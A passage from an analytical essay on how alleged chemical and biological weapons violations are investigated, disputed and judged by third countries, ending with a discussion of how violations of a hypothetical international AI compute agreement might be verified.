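| Chlorine at Douma, 2018 | Yes | After two weeks; none for the attribution team | Strong on the gas, good on the culprit | Two OPCW teams | The second team blamed the Syrian air force | US, Britain, France: a government attack. Syria, Russia: staged |
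| Novichok in Salisbury, 2018 | Almost certainly | Full | Strong on the poison, partly secret on the culprit | OPCW, on the poison only | Poison confirmed | Britain: Russia did it. Russia: most of the Council did not back Britain |
| Navalny's poisoning, 2020 | Very probably | To the patient in Berlin, none in Russia | Strong on the poison, circumstantial on the culprit | OPCW, on the poison only | Poison confirmed | Germany: Russia did not answer. Russia: nor did Germany |
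| US-funded laboratories in Ukraine, 2022 | Very probably not | None | Weak | BWC members, then the Security Council | No conclusion and no inquiry | Russia: claims unanswered. US: disinformation exposed |
| Russian tear gas in Ukraine, from 2022 | Very probably | To samples and witnesses, not to the trenches | Strong on the gas, moderate on the culprit | OPCW, on the gas only | Gas confirmed | Ukraine: charge confirmed. Russia: "discrepancies" |

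Five of the charges were true or probably true and three were probably false, but the accused denied all eight, so outsiders could learn almost nothing from a denial. These cases are not a representative sample, because suspicions that governments settle in private leave no public dispute to study. But they are varied enough to test the usual explanations by looking for a case in which the supposed cause was missing.

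### Disputants who can block the conclusion

Goldblat identified the main flaw in the BWC's procedure before the treaty entered into force. In the 1972 SIPRI yearbook, he warned that the Security Council's permanent members could "veto even a technical enquiry" into themselves or their allies. He expected any allegation to become a political quarrel at once, because it would reach the Council before anyone had checked the facts. He wanted a standing group of experts to do the fact-finding, completely separate from political judgement. They would go wherever a member asked, under criteria agreed in advance.

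The negotiations started with a British draft from 1969 that was closer to this. According to Hansard (1971), the record of the British Parliament, the draft included a procedure for complaints of alleged use that involved the UN Secretary-General. The final text came from a Soviet redraft of March 1971 that did not include this procedure.

BWC members later gave disputants a similar power in consultative meetings, where the accuser and the accused must both accept any conclusion. Zanders argues that more time or outside technical advice would therefore not have changed the result in 1997. That is true of the formal result, but good advice could still have helped the dozens of governments in the room that offered no written opinion.

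OPCW members could act without the consent of the countries in a dispute. In the Syrian case, they voted over Russia's objections to create the attribution team in 2018 and to suspend Syria's rights in 2021. Syria and Russia kept claiming to be right despite the team's findings and the suspension.

No state could veto the yellow rain inquiry either, because the General Assembly set it up by majority vote. Even without a veto to block a finding, the experts reached no firm conclusion, because Laos would not let them in to gather evidence.

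The OPCW's inspectors are the closest thing to the body Goldblat wanted. He predicted a guilty state would probably refuse to cooperate with such experts, as Syria later did. He also thought their existence would deter violations. That looks too optimistic, because chlorine attacks in Syria continued for years after the Fact-Finding Mission began its work. Finally, he hoped an innocent state could clear itself by inviting inspectors in. Governments have rarely tried this. Georgia hosted a peer-review visit in 2018, but Russia kept accusing it.

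### Findings that stop short of a culprit

If inspectors may establish what happened but not who did it, both sides can quote the same report in their favor. Ukraine told the OPCW's Executive Council that the tear gas reports had confirmed its concerns about Russia. Russia could answer that none of the reports named Russian forces.

Douma is the best test because two OPCW teams investigated the attack and only the second had a mandate to name the culprit. Only that team could properly answer the claim that rescuers had staged the attack. Once it found Syria responsible, Syria could no longer say that nobody had, so Syria and Russia relied more on the argument that the team was illegal.

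Naming the culprit affected the penalty more than it affected the denials. OPCW members suspended Syria's rights only after the organisation's attribution team had blamed the Syrian air force for other attacks. Russia has not had its rights suspended over the Salisbury or Navalny poisonings, and no OPCW body was assigned to identify who was responsible for those. Russia is also much more powerful than Syria, which may explain part of the difference.

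### What delay destroys

Soutar blamed "the passage of time" for the failure to reach a conclusion about Cuba, and delay also hurt the investigations in Laos and Douma. But a shorter delay did not always mean clearer evidence. OPCW inspectors reached the first cylinder at Douma 14 days after the attack. They began work in Salisbury 17 days after the poisoning there, and they watched hospital staff in Berlin take Navalny's blood 17 days after he fell ill. The evidence from Salisbury and Berlin was clearer because Novichok, unlike chlorine, lasted long enough to find, and because the governments in control of the scene wanted the inspectors to succeed. At Douma, the accused government and its ally controlled the scene.

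Prompt sampling made the identification of the poison hard to refute, but it left room to dispute who was responsible. Russia argued about who had made the Novichok, where it had entered the samples and who had invited the inspectors, but it did not prove that any laboratory had misidentified the poison.

Some evidence also survives long delays. At Sverdlovsk, the addresses of the dead and the wind records were still usable after 13 years. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany) reports that inspectors in Syria have recovered more than 70 rockets and bombs, ingredients for sarin, and the stabiliser hexamine. Investigators had already treated hexamine as a sign of the government's own sarin at Ghouta and Ltamenah. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets resemble those fired at Ghouta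 in 2013.

A Syrian official says the new government has also given the OPCW about 100,000 documents, including some on who ordered attacks (Jeles 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, state news agency). In both countries, the best evidence came out only after the accused government had lost power, which no accuser can count on.

### The same work in innocent and guilty hands

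Goldblat wrote that preparations for defence against germ weapons "at certain stages are indistinguishable from offensive preparations". Members had not agreed how much of an agent a defensive programme needs, or who should judge. He suggested ending the secrecy around biological research and sharing defensive work between countries. The 2005 agreement between the Pentagon and Ukraine instead allowed restrictions on results, which gave Russia its best argument.

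This ambiguity can protect a guilty state, and it can just as easily leave an innocent one open to accusation. Soviet officials could say that Compound 19 was making a vaccine, and outsiders could not disprove it. Ukrainian scientists said that their strains were for public health, but there were no inspectors to confirm it.

Aerial bombs built for chemical agents leave much less room for argument about their purpose. In May 2026, the OPCW reported that it had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in Syria (Associated Press, 2026), which had no obvious civilian use. The Novichok on a door handle in Salisbury, England, was equally hard to explain as peaceful research. But ruling out a peaceful purpose narrows a dispute without necessarily ending it. In Salisbury, the argument moved to who was responsible.

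### Two readings of "not proven"

An inconclusive result can mean that investigators looked hard and found nothing, that they found mixed evidence, or that nobody looked. Politicians and newspapers tend to ignore the difference. After the 1997 meeting, one magazine reported that the UN had dismissed Cuba's claims. After the 2022 meeting, Russia treated the lack of consensus as proof that its questions still needed answers. Nobody had inspected anything in either case, so the results supported neither conclusion.

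An accusation can be "not proven" because nobody has investigated it yet. The OPCW called the information behind the tear gas accusations "insufficiently substantiated" six months before it confirmed tear gas in a grenade, so it was wrong to read the earlier statement as clearing Russia.

A definite finding prevents this kind of misreading. Once designated laboratories had confirmed which poison was used in Salisbury, Russia could not plausibly call that unproven. Lavrov instead used his claim about BZ to cast doubt on the testing.

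### Why it can be cheaper to attack the inspector

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how effective such attacks can be. Suppose an inspector reports a violation in 90% of cases where one occurred and in 5% of cases where none did. A report is then 18 times as likely if the charge is true than if it is false (0.90 ÷ 0.05), so it multiplies an observer's odds by 18. An observer who is initially 30% sure the charge is true has odds of 3 to 7. The report raises them to 54 to 7, or about 89%.

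Now suppose the observer thinks there is an even chance that the inspector would report a violation regardless of the evidence. The observer should expect a report in 95% of cases where there is a violation (half of 100% plus half of 90%) and in 52.5% of cases where there isn't (half of 100% plus half of 5%). The report now multiplies the odds of a violation by only 1.8, which raises the observer's estimate of its probability to about 44%.

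| Chance that the inspector would report a violation regardless | A report multiplies the odds by | Belief after the report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 89% |
| 1 in 10 | 6.3 | 73% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.8 | 44% |
| 1 in 2, but an honest inspector never makes a mistake | 2 | 46% |

An accused government could lower the observer's belief in its guilt from 89% to 44% by answering the evidence, but only with a rebuttal about ten times as likely to exist if the government was innocent as if it was guilty. A real alibi might be that strong. A guilty government has no real alibi, but it can always ask who chose the inspector, who paid for the laboratory and why the files are secret.

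The last row of the table shows that better laboratory work barely helps once an observer doubts the inspector's honesty. A matching report from a second, independent inspector whom the observer fully trusts would help much more, raising belief to about 93%.

Suspecting the inspector of a bias towards guilt gives the observer no reason to discount a report that finds no violation. However strong the suspicion, such a report lowers the observer's belief that the charge is true from 30% to about 4%. A consultative meeting without inspectors is likely to end without a finding whether or not the charge is true, so the observer should stay at 30%.

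An investigator who sometimes reports findings that favor the accused is also harder to dismiss as biased. The OPCW's teams in Syria found no nerve agents at Douma and confirmed chemical attacks by Islamic State as well as the government, as Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* notes. That record counts against the claim that the teams blamed Assad whatever the evidence showed.

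Critics of the Douma investigation still focus on the investigators. In *‘Highly Protected’*, an article for the website The Grayzone, Maté (2026) accused the OPCW of burying the opinion of German military toxicologists that chlorine had not killed the victims. The criticism has some basis, because the OPCW could have published the toxicologists' doubts, but outsiders learned of them from leaks. The chemical traces in the concrete and the flight records do not depend on the toxicologists' opinion, but a reader who concludes that the OPCW hides evidence will probably distrust its chemistry and flight data too.

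Manufactured doubt, the deliberate effort to make a sound finding look unproven, can therefore use true complaints as well as invented ones. Raising doubt also takes less work than answering it. The attribution team needed dozens of witnesses and a group of outside experts to answer the claim of staging, which its proponents can repeat at a single press conference.

### When both governments prefer an open question

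A government can also easily make an allegation in bad faith, that is, for political effect without believing it or wanting an answer, and can choose when to make it. In May 2022 Russia's UN ambassador told the Security Council that the Ukrainian laboratories threatened Russia, and used this to justify the invasion. A diplomat told Zanders that Russia's main aims at the consultative meeting were to justify the war and put Ukraine and the United States on the defensive. Zanders adds that such campaigns push other governments to show whose side they are on, and that half-remembered stories can revive suspicion years after being refuted.

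An accuser can get all of this without a finding, and a proper investigation might take it away. So an accuser with a weak case has reason to prefer that the question stay open, and so does a guilty government. Even an innocent government may prefer it, as the United States perhaps did in 1997. If both governments do, a procedure that needs their agreement will usually fail to settle the matter.

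Outsiders can rarely prove what an accuser believes. Haig's analysts seem to have been sincere about yellow rain, and Cuba may have been sincere about its thrips. Outsiders can more easily judge whether the accuser sought a test that could have gone against it. Britain and Germany asked the OPCW to test samples at laboratories they did not control, and a negative result would have badly embarrassed them. Russia was collecting signatures for its verdict before the consultative meeting had heard the defence. This standard is imperfect, since honest governments also hold back intelligence to protect their sources.

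### What an inconclusive result can still achieve

Some specialists think procedures can be useful even when they settle nothing. Think Global Health, a health policy website, argued that publishing the documents of the 2022 consultative meeting made the meeting harder to misrepresent. The documents included 36 statements by countries or groups of countries, and most of the statements rejected Russia's charges. Both governments still gave one-sided accounts, but anyone can check them against the documents.

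Inconclusive talks can also calm a dispute. Cuba and the United States dropped the matter of the insects after 1997. The same procedure did not calm the dispute in 2022. The Trench's *Maintaining treaty integrity in the face of biological disinformation warfare* (2022) points out that one depositary of the treaty was accusing another, and that both were permanent members of the Security Council. Russia was also at war with Ukraine. A meeting can probably give governments a dignified way to stop arguing only if they want to stop.

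Accusations may also hurt the accused state without a formal verdict. In November 2026 Russia received only 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia in the election for the OPCW's Executive Council, its fourth defeat in a row, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that a state that systematically violates the treaty cannot oversee it, the Ukrainian site bigmir.net reported. No OPCW body had found Russia responsible for an attack. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine must have lost it votes, so it is impossible to say how much the chemical accusations contributed.

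Russia used the defeat to attack the institution. According to Vesti.ru, Tarabrin complained that a politically united bloc now held more than a third of the Council's seats. The complaint has some basis, since a bloc that size can block any decision that needs a two-thirds majority, though it could not pass one alone.

Syria's declaration of its chemical arsenal offers the best argument for an inconclusive result. From 2014 the OPCW could not confirm that the declaration was accurate or complete (UN Geneva, 2026). Syria kept supplying new information, some of which contradicted its earlier statements, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Middle Eastern politics. The OPCW neither cleared Syria nor claimed to know what it was hiding. It kept the case open and maintained a record of unresolved issues until a new government let inspectors into the undeclared sites in 2026. The consultative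 meetings of 1997 and 2022 produced no comparable list of facts still to be checked.

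## How third countries receive accusations

Accusing and accused governments rarely persuade each other, so they aim much of what they say at third countries, the states that are neither party to a dispute nor closely allied with either side. Most third countries avoid saying whether an accusation is true. The fullest record of how they do this comes from the 2022 meeting on American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, because so many delegations published their statements.

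### What 90 delegations said in 2022

Lentzos read the available statements, press releases and other documents from the meeting and sorted the delegations by what they said about Russia's accusations.

| Position | States | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged a violation | 1 | Russia |
| Backed Russia's use of the procedure and said it had raised questions to answer | 8 | Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Syria, Venezuela, Zimbabwe |
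| Rejected the charges | 42 | EU members, Norway, Switzerland |
| Supported the treaty and its procedure without judging the charges | 12 | Chile, South Africa |
| Attended but published no view | 25 | Iraq, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| Denied the charges as the accused | 2 | Ukraine, United States |

Another 99 states that could have attended stayed away.

Most news reports and commentaries reduced all this to a score of 35 to 7 in favour of the United States. The 35 matches the number of BWC members that backed a statement the Czech Republic read out for the EU and its partners. The 7 are the states that joined Russia in a closing statement. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on the Results of the Consultative meeting* (2022) reproduces that statement.

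None of the seven governments on Russia's side of that score had said it believed Russia, though anyone who sees the score will assume they all did. Syria, which owed Moscow a great deal, praised the professionalism of the Russian presentations and noted that the accused had made no serious attempt to answer. Iran defended Russia's right to call the meeting but did not sign the closing statement. China went furthest, submitting its own list of questions and supporting taking the matter further, but it did not allege a violation either. The score also omits seven other governments that rejected the charges separately from the EU, and 37 that attended without taking a side.

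The 35 can't be counted as separate assessments of the evidence either, because EU members coordinate their positions and a government can support a joint text without asking its own biologists to read Russia's documents. It is more informative that no other government repeated Russia's accusation, not even those with strong political reasons to please Russia. This doesn't mean the other governments were all satisfied with the American answers.

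A country's silence is harder to interpret. Iraq and Jordan published nothing at the meeting, but a week earlier, on 29 August, they had joined the United States, Ukraine and six other countries in a statement praising the threat reduction programme that Russia was attacking. They evidently valued the programme but did not want to be seen arguing with Russia. IANSA (2022), a network of groups that campaign on small arms, called most BWC members "simply uninterested in the hard work" of keeping the world free of biological weapons, which may be true of some.

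### Who abstained on Syria

OPCW members voted by roll call to create the attribution team in 2018 and to suspend Syria's rights in 2021. The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* breaks down both votes by region. Each cell below gives the 2018 figure, then the 2021 figure.

| Region (members) | Yes | No | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa (52) | 9, 11 | 7, 1 | 7, 16 | 29, 24 |
| Asia (56) | 17, 16 | 12, 9 | 12, 16 | 15, 15 |
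| Eastern Europe (23) | 18, 18 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Latin America and Caribbean (33) | 10, 14 | 3, 2 | 7, 1 | 13, 16 |
| Western Europe and others (29) | 28, 28 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Total (193) | 82, 87 | 24, 15 | 27, 34 | 60, 57 |

The Trench concludes that a majority in every region supported the 2021 decision, which is true only if abstentions are left out, as they are under the OPCW's voting rule. In Africa, 16 states abstained and 11 voted yes. In Asia, as many states abstained as voted yes. African and Asian states accounted for 32 of the 34 abstentions.

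Latin America moved the other way. Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, Guatemala, Panama and Uruguay abstained in the 2018 vote on the attribution team but voted to suspend Syria in 2021. Mexico supported the team in 2018 and was the region's only abstainer in 2021. It may have wanted investigators to name the culprit but not wanted members to impose a penalty.

The biggest change across all regions was that fewer governments were willing to defend Syria openly. The number of no votes fell by nine, and eight states, including India, South Africa and Vietnam, moved from no to abstaining. Only Botswana and the Philippines moved from no to yes. Six states moved from yes to abstaining, and none moved from yes to no.

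The figures for states that did not vote are less reliable. The Trench counts Cuba as unregistered in 2018, for example, but the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) shows that Cuba attended and voted on several amendments before missing the final vote. A state may also miss a vote for reasons unrelated to Syria, such as having no delegate in the room or having lost its vote by falling too far behind with its dues.

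### What a secret ballot adds

A government voting in public has to consider how Moscow or Washington will react. The OPCW fills contested seats on its Executive Council by secret ballot, which removes most of that pressure. In November 2026, Russia lost to Poland and Estonia with 46 votes to their 117 and 111, according to figures from Ukraine's foreign minister that Ukrinform published.

If each member could vote for two of the three candidates, those 274 votes came from at least 137 ballots, and Russia's name was on at most about a third of them. Russia lost heavily but still did better than in some open votes. Only 15 states had voted against suspending Syria. In November 2022, a Russian draft resolution on the UN Secretary-General's investigation mechanism received 30 votes in a committee of the UN General Assembly, with 65 against and 77 abstentions, as Lentzos reports in *Biological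 weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*.

The ballot doesn't show that a dozen or more governments quietly sympathise with Russia, because members were choosing who would sit on the Council. A government that believed every accusation about Novichok could still vote for Russia, either because Russia had promised to support that government's candidate elsewhere or because it thought the Council would work better with a major power on it.

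The result also does not show that countries that abstain in public condemn Russia's chemical weapons record in private. Eight days before the Ukrainian report of the OPCW result, Russia had also lost two elections at the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates radio frequencies, and those had nothing to do with chemical weapons. EconoTimes' *Russia Fails to Win ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board Seats* (2026) reports that Russia received 72 votes for one body and 58 for the other. Russia did worse at the OPCW, and some countries may have been penalizing it further for the poisonings and the tear gas, but the results are hard to compare because the rivals and the number of voters were different.

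Russia's foreign ministry said that the country's 2025 defeat in the election for the OPCW's executive council was political and that Russia met every criterion for membership, according to *Россия не вошла в исполнительный совет ОЗХО на 2026 год* (Gertsen, 2025). The result was surely political, because elections are. But these cases can't show whether secrecy changes what governments say about an accusation, because members never answered the same question both in secret and in public.

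Opinion on Russian proposals seems to have been fairly stable. The 2022 result on the Secretary-General's mechanism was very similar to those of 2020 and 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine and brought its charges to the BWC. Neither the invasion nor the charges appear to have changed many governments' positions on the mechanism.

### Dependence and non-alignment

A country's dependence on one of the disputants explains firm votes better than abstentions, even though it is the simplest explanation for abstaining. The Trench identifies the most reliable opponents of action against Syria as Russia and its military allies, China and some states close to it, and a small group of anti-Western governments. A country with ties to both sides may support each of them in turn. Armenia, then a Russian treaty ally, voted against suspending Syria in 2021 and signed the American statement on threat reduction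 in August 2022.

India's votes at the 2018 special session do not look like simple loyalty to Russia, though India is often described as reluctant to offend such a major supplier of its weapons. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment to the British draft that created the attribution team. Russia voted for all five amendments, while India voted against all five and then against the draft itself. South Africa also opposed the draft, but it had voted for every amendment.

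India explained its reasons in *Explanation of Vote by India on the Draft Decision by UK* (Indian Embassy in the Netherlands, 2018). India said that those who used chemical weapons must be held accountable, but that the draft amounted to amending the treaty without following the amendment procedure. It complained that the sponsors had not finished consulting other members. It also feared that the Director-General would gain "unprecedented and unchecked powers", and objected that "the investigator also assumes the role of the judge".

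That last point is overstated, because the attribution team reports its findings and the members decide what to do about them. The worry about consultation is more reasonable. According to SIPRI, the sponsors circulated their revised draft only four days before the session opened. India said it was still willing to discuss attribution within the treaty's framework, and by 2021 it had moved to abstaining. Governments can raise legal objections to avoid a political choice, but the sponsors could have tested India's sincerity by giving it more time and separating investigation more clearly from judgment.

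Many governments stay out of quarrels between great powers as a matter of principle. When Russia's proposal for an inquiry into the Ukrainian laboratories failed in the Security Council, India said that members should deal with such matters "through consultations and cooperation between the relevant parties" (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanation of Vote*, 2022). On that view, it was mainly up to Russia, Ukraine and the United States to settle the dispute.

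Sundelson and colleagues measured how this reticence affected the BWC review conference a few weeks later by timing every statement about Russia's charges in all the recordings. These statements took up about 185 minutes, or 5.5% of the recorded time. Russia used 83.5 of those minutes, Western states 46.5 and Eastern European states 29.2. The non-aligned group spoke least of all the regional groups. China was its only member to discuss the charges explicitly, and it spent less than three minutes presenting them as legitimate.

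Russian delegates exploited the silence by telling the conference that "only Western countries" had disputed their evidence, although almost no country outside the West had supported Russia either. The Trench warns that such arguments can be self-fulfilling. If governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America come to see chemical weapons disputes as a contest between East and West, they may stop voting for either side, however good the evidence is.

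Non-alignment only partly explains how countries vote. Botswana and the Philippines belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 countries outside the major power blocs, yet both voted to suspend Syria. Brazil abstained in 2018 but voted yes in 2021, while keeping its independent foreign policy.

### Access to biology and chemistry

Many poorer countries joined these treaties partly to gain access to science. In Article X of the BWC, members promise the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. *BWC Article X* (2025), a study of how members understand that promise, describes a long dispute over export controls and sanctions. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela lead the complaints that American restrictions keep medical and biological supplies from them. All three were among the eight states that supported Russia's questions in 2022.

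Countries that receive help have a different interest. Liberia, Sierra Leone, Uganda and the Philippines, along with Iraq and Jordan, were among the governments that signed the August 2022 statement with the United States and Ukraine. Some developing countries feared that accusations like Russia's would make donors more cautious, and these governments stood to lose help if that happened.

India mentioned the importance of peaceful cooperation in its explanation to the Security Council. Littlewood and Lentzos's *Russia (again) peddles its debunked US-Ukrainian bioweapons claims at the United Nations* argues that the "carefully crafted abstentions" helped protect both the right to cooperate and the right to bring a complaint. This reading is generous, since the ten governments that abstained had not agreed among themselves, but it fits what India said.

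This concern explains abstentions better than it explains support for either side. Many governments want foreign funding for their laboratories, which gives them reason to resist Russia's charges, but they also resent export controls, which gives them reason not to side with Washington. South Africa has told other members that transferring technology and equipment for peaceful purposes "remains important".

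### Iraq in 2003 and the refusal of inspections in 2001

American accusations also remind third countries of Iraq. On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. UN inspectors had been back in the country since November and had found only a small number of empty chemical munitions. Six undecided Council members (Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan) never committed to supporting a resolution authorising war, and the United States and its allies withdrew their draft in March.

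The invasion went ahead anyway. American search teams found no mobile factories and no chemical or biological weapons apart from munitions made before 1991. The main source for the claim about the factories, an Iraqi engineer living in Germany, later admitted that he had made it up. The six governments had been right to withhold their support while inspectors were still working.

That is a good reason for any third country to distrust an accusation that rests on secret American intelligence. It is much less clear whether it has caused many abstentions since. India's long explanation in 2018 does not mention Iraq, but diplomats have little to gain from bringing it up. Chile and Mexico, which had resisted American pressure in 2003, both voted in 2018 to let the OPCW name those responsible for attacks in Syria. Their votes suggest that they learned to rely on international inspectors rather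 than to disbelieve Washington whatever the evidence.

The American rejection of the BWC inspection protocol in 2001 gives Russia another argument. Sundelson and colleagues found that Russian delegates repeatedly blamed the United States for the lack of inspectors and said it wanted to hide illegal work. The delegates ignored later American statements of interest in resuming verification talks.

Many third countries want inspectors. The twelve countries in Geneva that supported only the procedure said proper verification would resolve questions like Russia's, and Brazil told the Security Council that negotiations on a binding protocol should resume. South Africa (2023) welcomed a working group session on verification as the first such discussion under the BWC in twenty years. But a government can want inspectors and still reject a particular charge as baseless. The grievance over 2001 is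 therefore a better explanation for why many governments talked about verification than for why they withheld a verdict.

### Too few people to read the evidence

A small mission in Geneva may have two or three diplomats covering every disarmament treaty, none of whom is a microbiologist. It is sensible for such a mission to say nothing about hundreds of pages of strain lists and contracts. South Africa (2022) described one attempt to build expertise on chemical weapons, a course in analytical chemistry that it ran for African members of the OPCW from 23 May to 3 June that year. It also called for training based on "national needs assessments".

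Lack of expertise matters more under the BWC, where members have to assess the evidence themselves. In the Syrian case, OPCW staff and outside specialists had already assessed the evidence and explained the results in plain language. Thirty-four members still abstained, most of them probably for reasons other than lack of expertise.

### What the public believes

Government positions are a poor guide to public opinion. A foreign ministry may abstain from a vote on an accusation that most people in the country believe, or reject one that is popular on local television.

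Pollsters would need to ask about true and false charges in the same survey. Suppose 30% of respondents in a country believe that the United States made biological weapons in Ukraine. If only 10% believe that Syria's government used chlorine at Douma, Russian claims are persuasive there. If 60% believe the Douma charge, people may simply be inclined to believe accusations of this kind. An experiment could show randomly chosen groups the Ukraine charge alone, with an American denial, or with a report by scientists from their own country. Comparing the groups would show whether the scientists' report changed people's beliefs, which can't be learned from diplomats' speeches.

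### What seems to change governments' minds

Independent findings have the best record with third countries. Opposition to action against Syria shrank between the two OPCW votes, after the attribution team had published its first findings against the Syrian air force. Syria had also ignored the Executive Council's deadline to declare its weapons, so the findings may not explain the whole drop. But we would expect this pattern if credible findings make it embarrassing for governments to defend the accused and leave them free to abstain.

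Answering accusations at the meeting where they are raised may also help persuade other countries. In Geneva, Mexico had supported the consultation without rejecting the charges. By late October it was one of seven Security Council members saying that they had listened to Russia, studied its documents and found no evidence for its allegations. Norway said it had heard and read nothing "that even comes close to substantiating" them. Mexico's move is the more informative of the two because Norway would probably have sided with the United States anyway, though a single case proves little.

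At the review conference, most of Russia's critics stopped explaining why they rejected its charges. Apart from Georgia and the United States, none spoke against the charges for more than three minutes at a time, and most took less than one. Sundelson and colleagues describe these statements as dismissive and nearly empty of argument. Delegates were understandably tired of the subject, and long rebuttals would have spent more of the conference's time on Russia's charges. But a newcomer would have heard Russia describe vials of cholera and anthrax in detail, and then a series of Western governments say that the matter was closed. The critics could have given every delegation a short written answer to each claim, which would have taken almost no speaking time.

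Governments may also trust their own specialists more than anyone else's. In 2018, diplomats and experts from 17 countries visited the American-funded laboratory in Georgia and dismissed the charges against it. Russia replied that Western countries had "programmed in advance" what such visitors would see. A future host could weaken that objection by letting India, South Africa and Brazil choose some of the visitors and decide which rooms to open.

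## Would violations of an AI agreement be harder to judge than chemical weapons use?

How hard a violation would be to judge depends mostly on what the agreement forbids. A government would struggle to deny that it had built a large undeclared data centre. But if it trained a model beyond an agreed limit, or let a permitted model make forbidden decisions, outsiders might have less evidence to examine than the OPCW had after any of the attacks it investigated.

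### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China lead in AI, and neither has accepted an international limit on the AI systems it may build. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for discussing AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The channel gives officials a way to ask each other what happened, much as Article V of the BWC does.

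Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping went a little further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports US treasury secretary Scott Bessent's account of the agreement. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second rule allows much more than the first. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

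The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it deals with human rights and democracy and lets governments exempt national security. UN members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. AI companies have also made voluntary safety commitments, but these differ from a treaty because a company can withdraw its promise and a foreign government has no right to complain if the company breaks it.

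The three accusations below are therefore invented. In each, governments have agreed on stricter rules, and the accuser has only the evidence it can gather from outside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways to gather such evidence: satellites and other remote sensing, informants, measurements of electricity use, customs records and financial intelligence.

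### An undeclared data centre

Suppose members must declare every site with more than 10,000 AI chips. Satellite photographs show a long new building with rows of cooling units beside a hydroelectric dam, in a country that has not declared the site. A neighbour accuses the country of hiding 50,000 chips there.

If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site would draw 70 megawatts and turn nearly all of it into heat. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images especially promising because heat on that scale is hard to mask. They also describe how a government might try to mask it, by building underground, pumping the heat into a lake or putting the data centre inside a power plant. But each of these methods hides only one sign of the site. An underground site still needs tens of thousands of chips, which somebody has to make, ship and pay for.

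The accused government could hardly deny that the building exists, so it would probably say that it is a cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary cloud computing centre, which also give off a lot of heat and have many fans. Whether the site breaks the rule depends on which chips are inside, and a photograph of the roof cannot show that. Shipping and payment records might reveal the chips, as might a technician who had worked there. An informant's word alone would not be enough, since the engineer who described Iraq's mobile weapons factories had made them up.

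It would be much easier to say who was responsible than it was at Douma, where investigators had to work out whose helicopter had been overhead. The government that controls the territory must declare the site, whichever company built it. The agreement would only need to say what happens when a foreign company owns the site.

The accuser could also share much of its evidence. Any government can buy commercial satellite images and compare them with older ones, so India or Brazil would not have to trust American or Chinese intelligence. The evidence would also last longer than evidence of a chemical attack, because a data centre stands for years. Its owner could remove the chips, but 50,000 chips fill about 700 racks at 72 chips per rack, and the lorries carrying them might appear in the next set of images.

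### A secret training run

Suppose an AI agreement bars its members from training a model with more than 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵. One member has declared a data centre with 100,000 chips and says it uses them to answer customers' questions. A rival claims that the member used the chips for 90 days on a single illegal training run.

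Measurements of the site's electricity use show that the chips were busy the whole time. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so 100,000 chips worked for a total of 7.8 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. To convert this to a number of operations, the rival has to guess how much useful work each chip did per second. Suppose each chip's top speed is 10¹⁵ operations per second, a rate no real training run sustains.

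| What the chips were doing | Useful operations per chip per second | Total training operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training at 20% of top speed | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Training at 40% of top speed | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Training at 50%, with less precise arithmetic that doubles the top speed | 10¹⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Answering customers' questions | None for training | 0 |

The same electricity use could come from a training run at about half the limit, a run at more than twice the limit, or no training at all. Wasil and colleagues accept that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. The pattern of power use might help a little, because customer demand varies by hour while training continues day and night. But an operator could run delayed jobs in the quiet hours to keep power use just as steady. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements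 About AI Development*, judge that it would probably be difficult to tell training from other work by power consumption when a well-resourced government is trying to hide the training.

Power measurements are better at ruling out violations at small sites. A site with 5,000 chips could not exceed about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, even on the most generous assumption in the table. But twenty such sites linked together have the same 100,000 chips, and each would draw only about 7 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government that wanted to cheat would spread out its training like this, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small sites.

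An accused government could admit the training and still deny that it broke the rule. For example, it might have stopped at 2 × 10²⁶ operations, saved the model, and called the next 2 × 10²⁶ a new project. Members would need to agree in advance whether the limit covers such continuations, failed attempts, and the later training that turns a raw model into a useful product.

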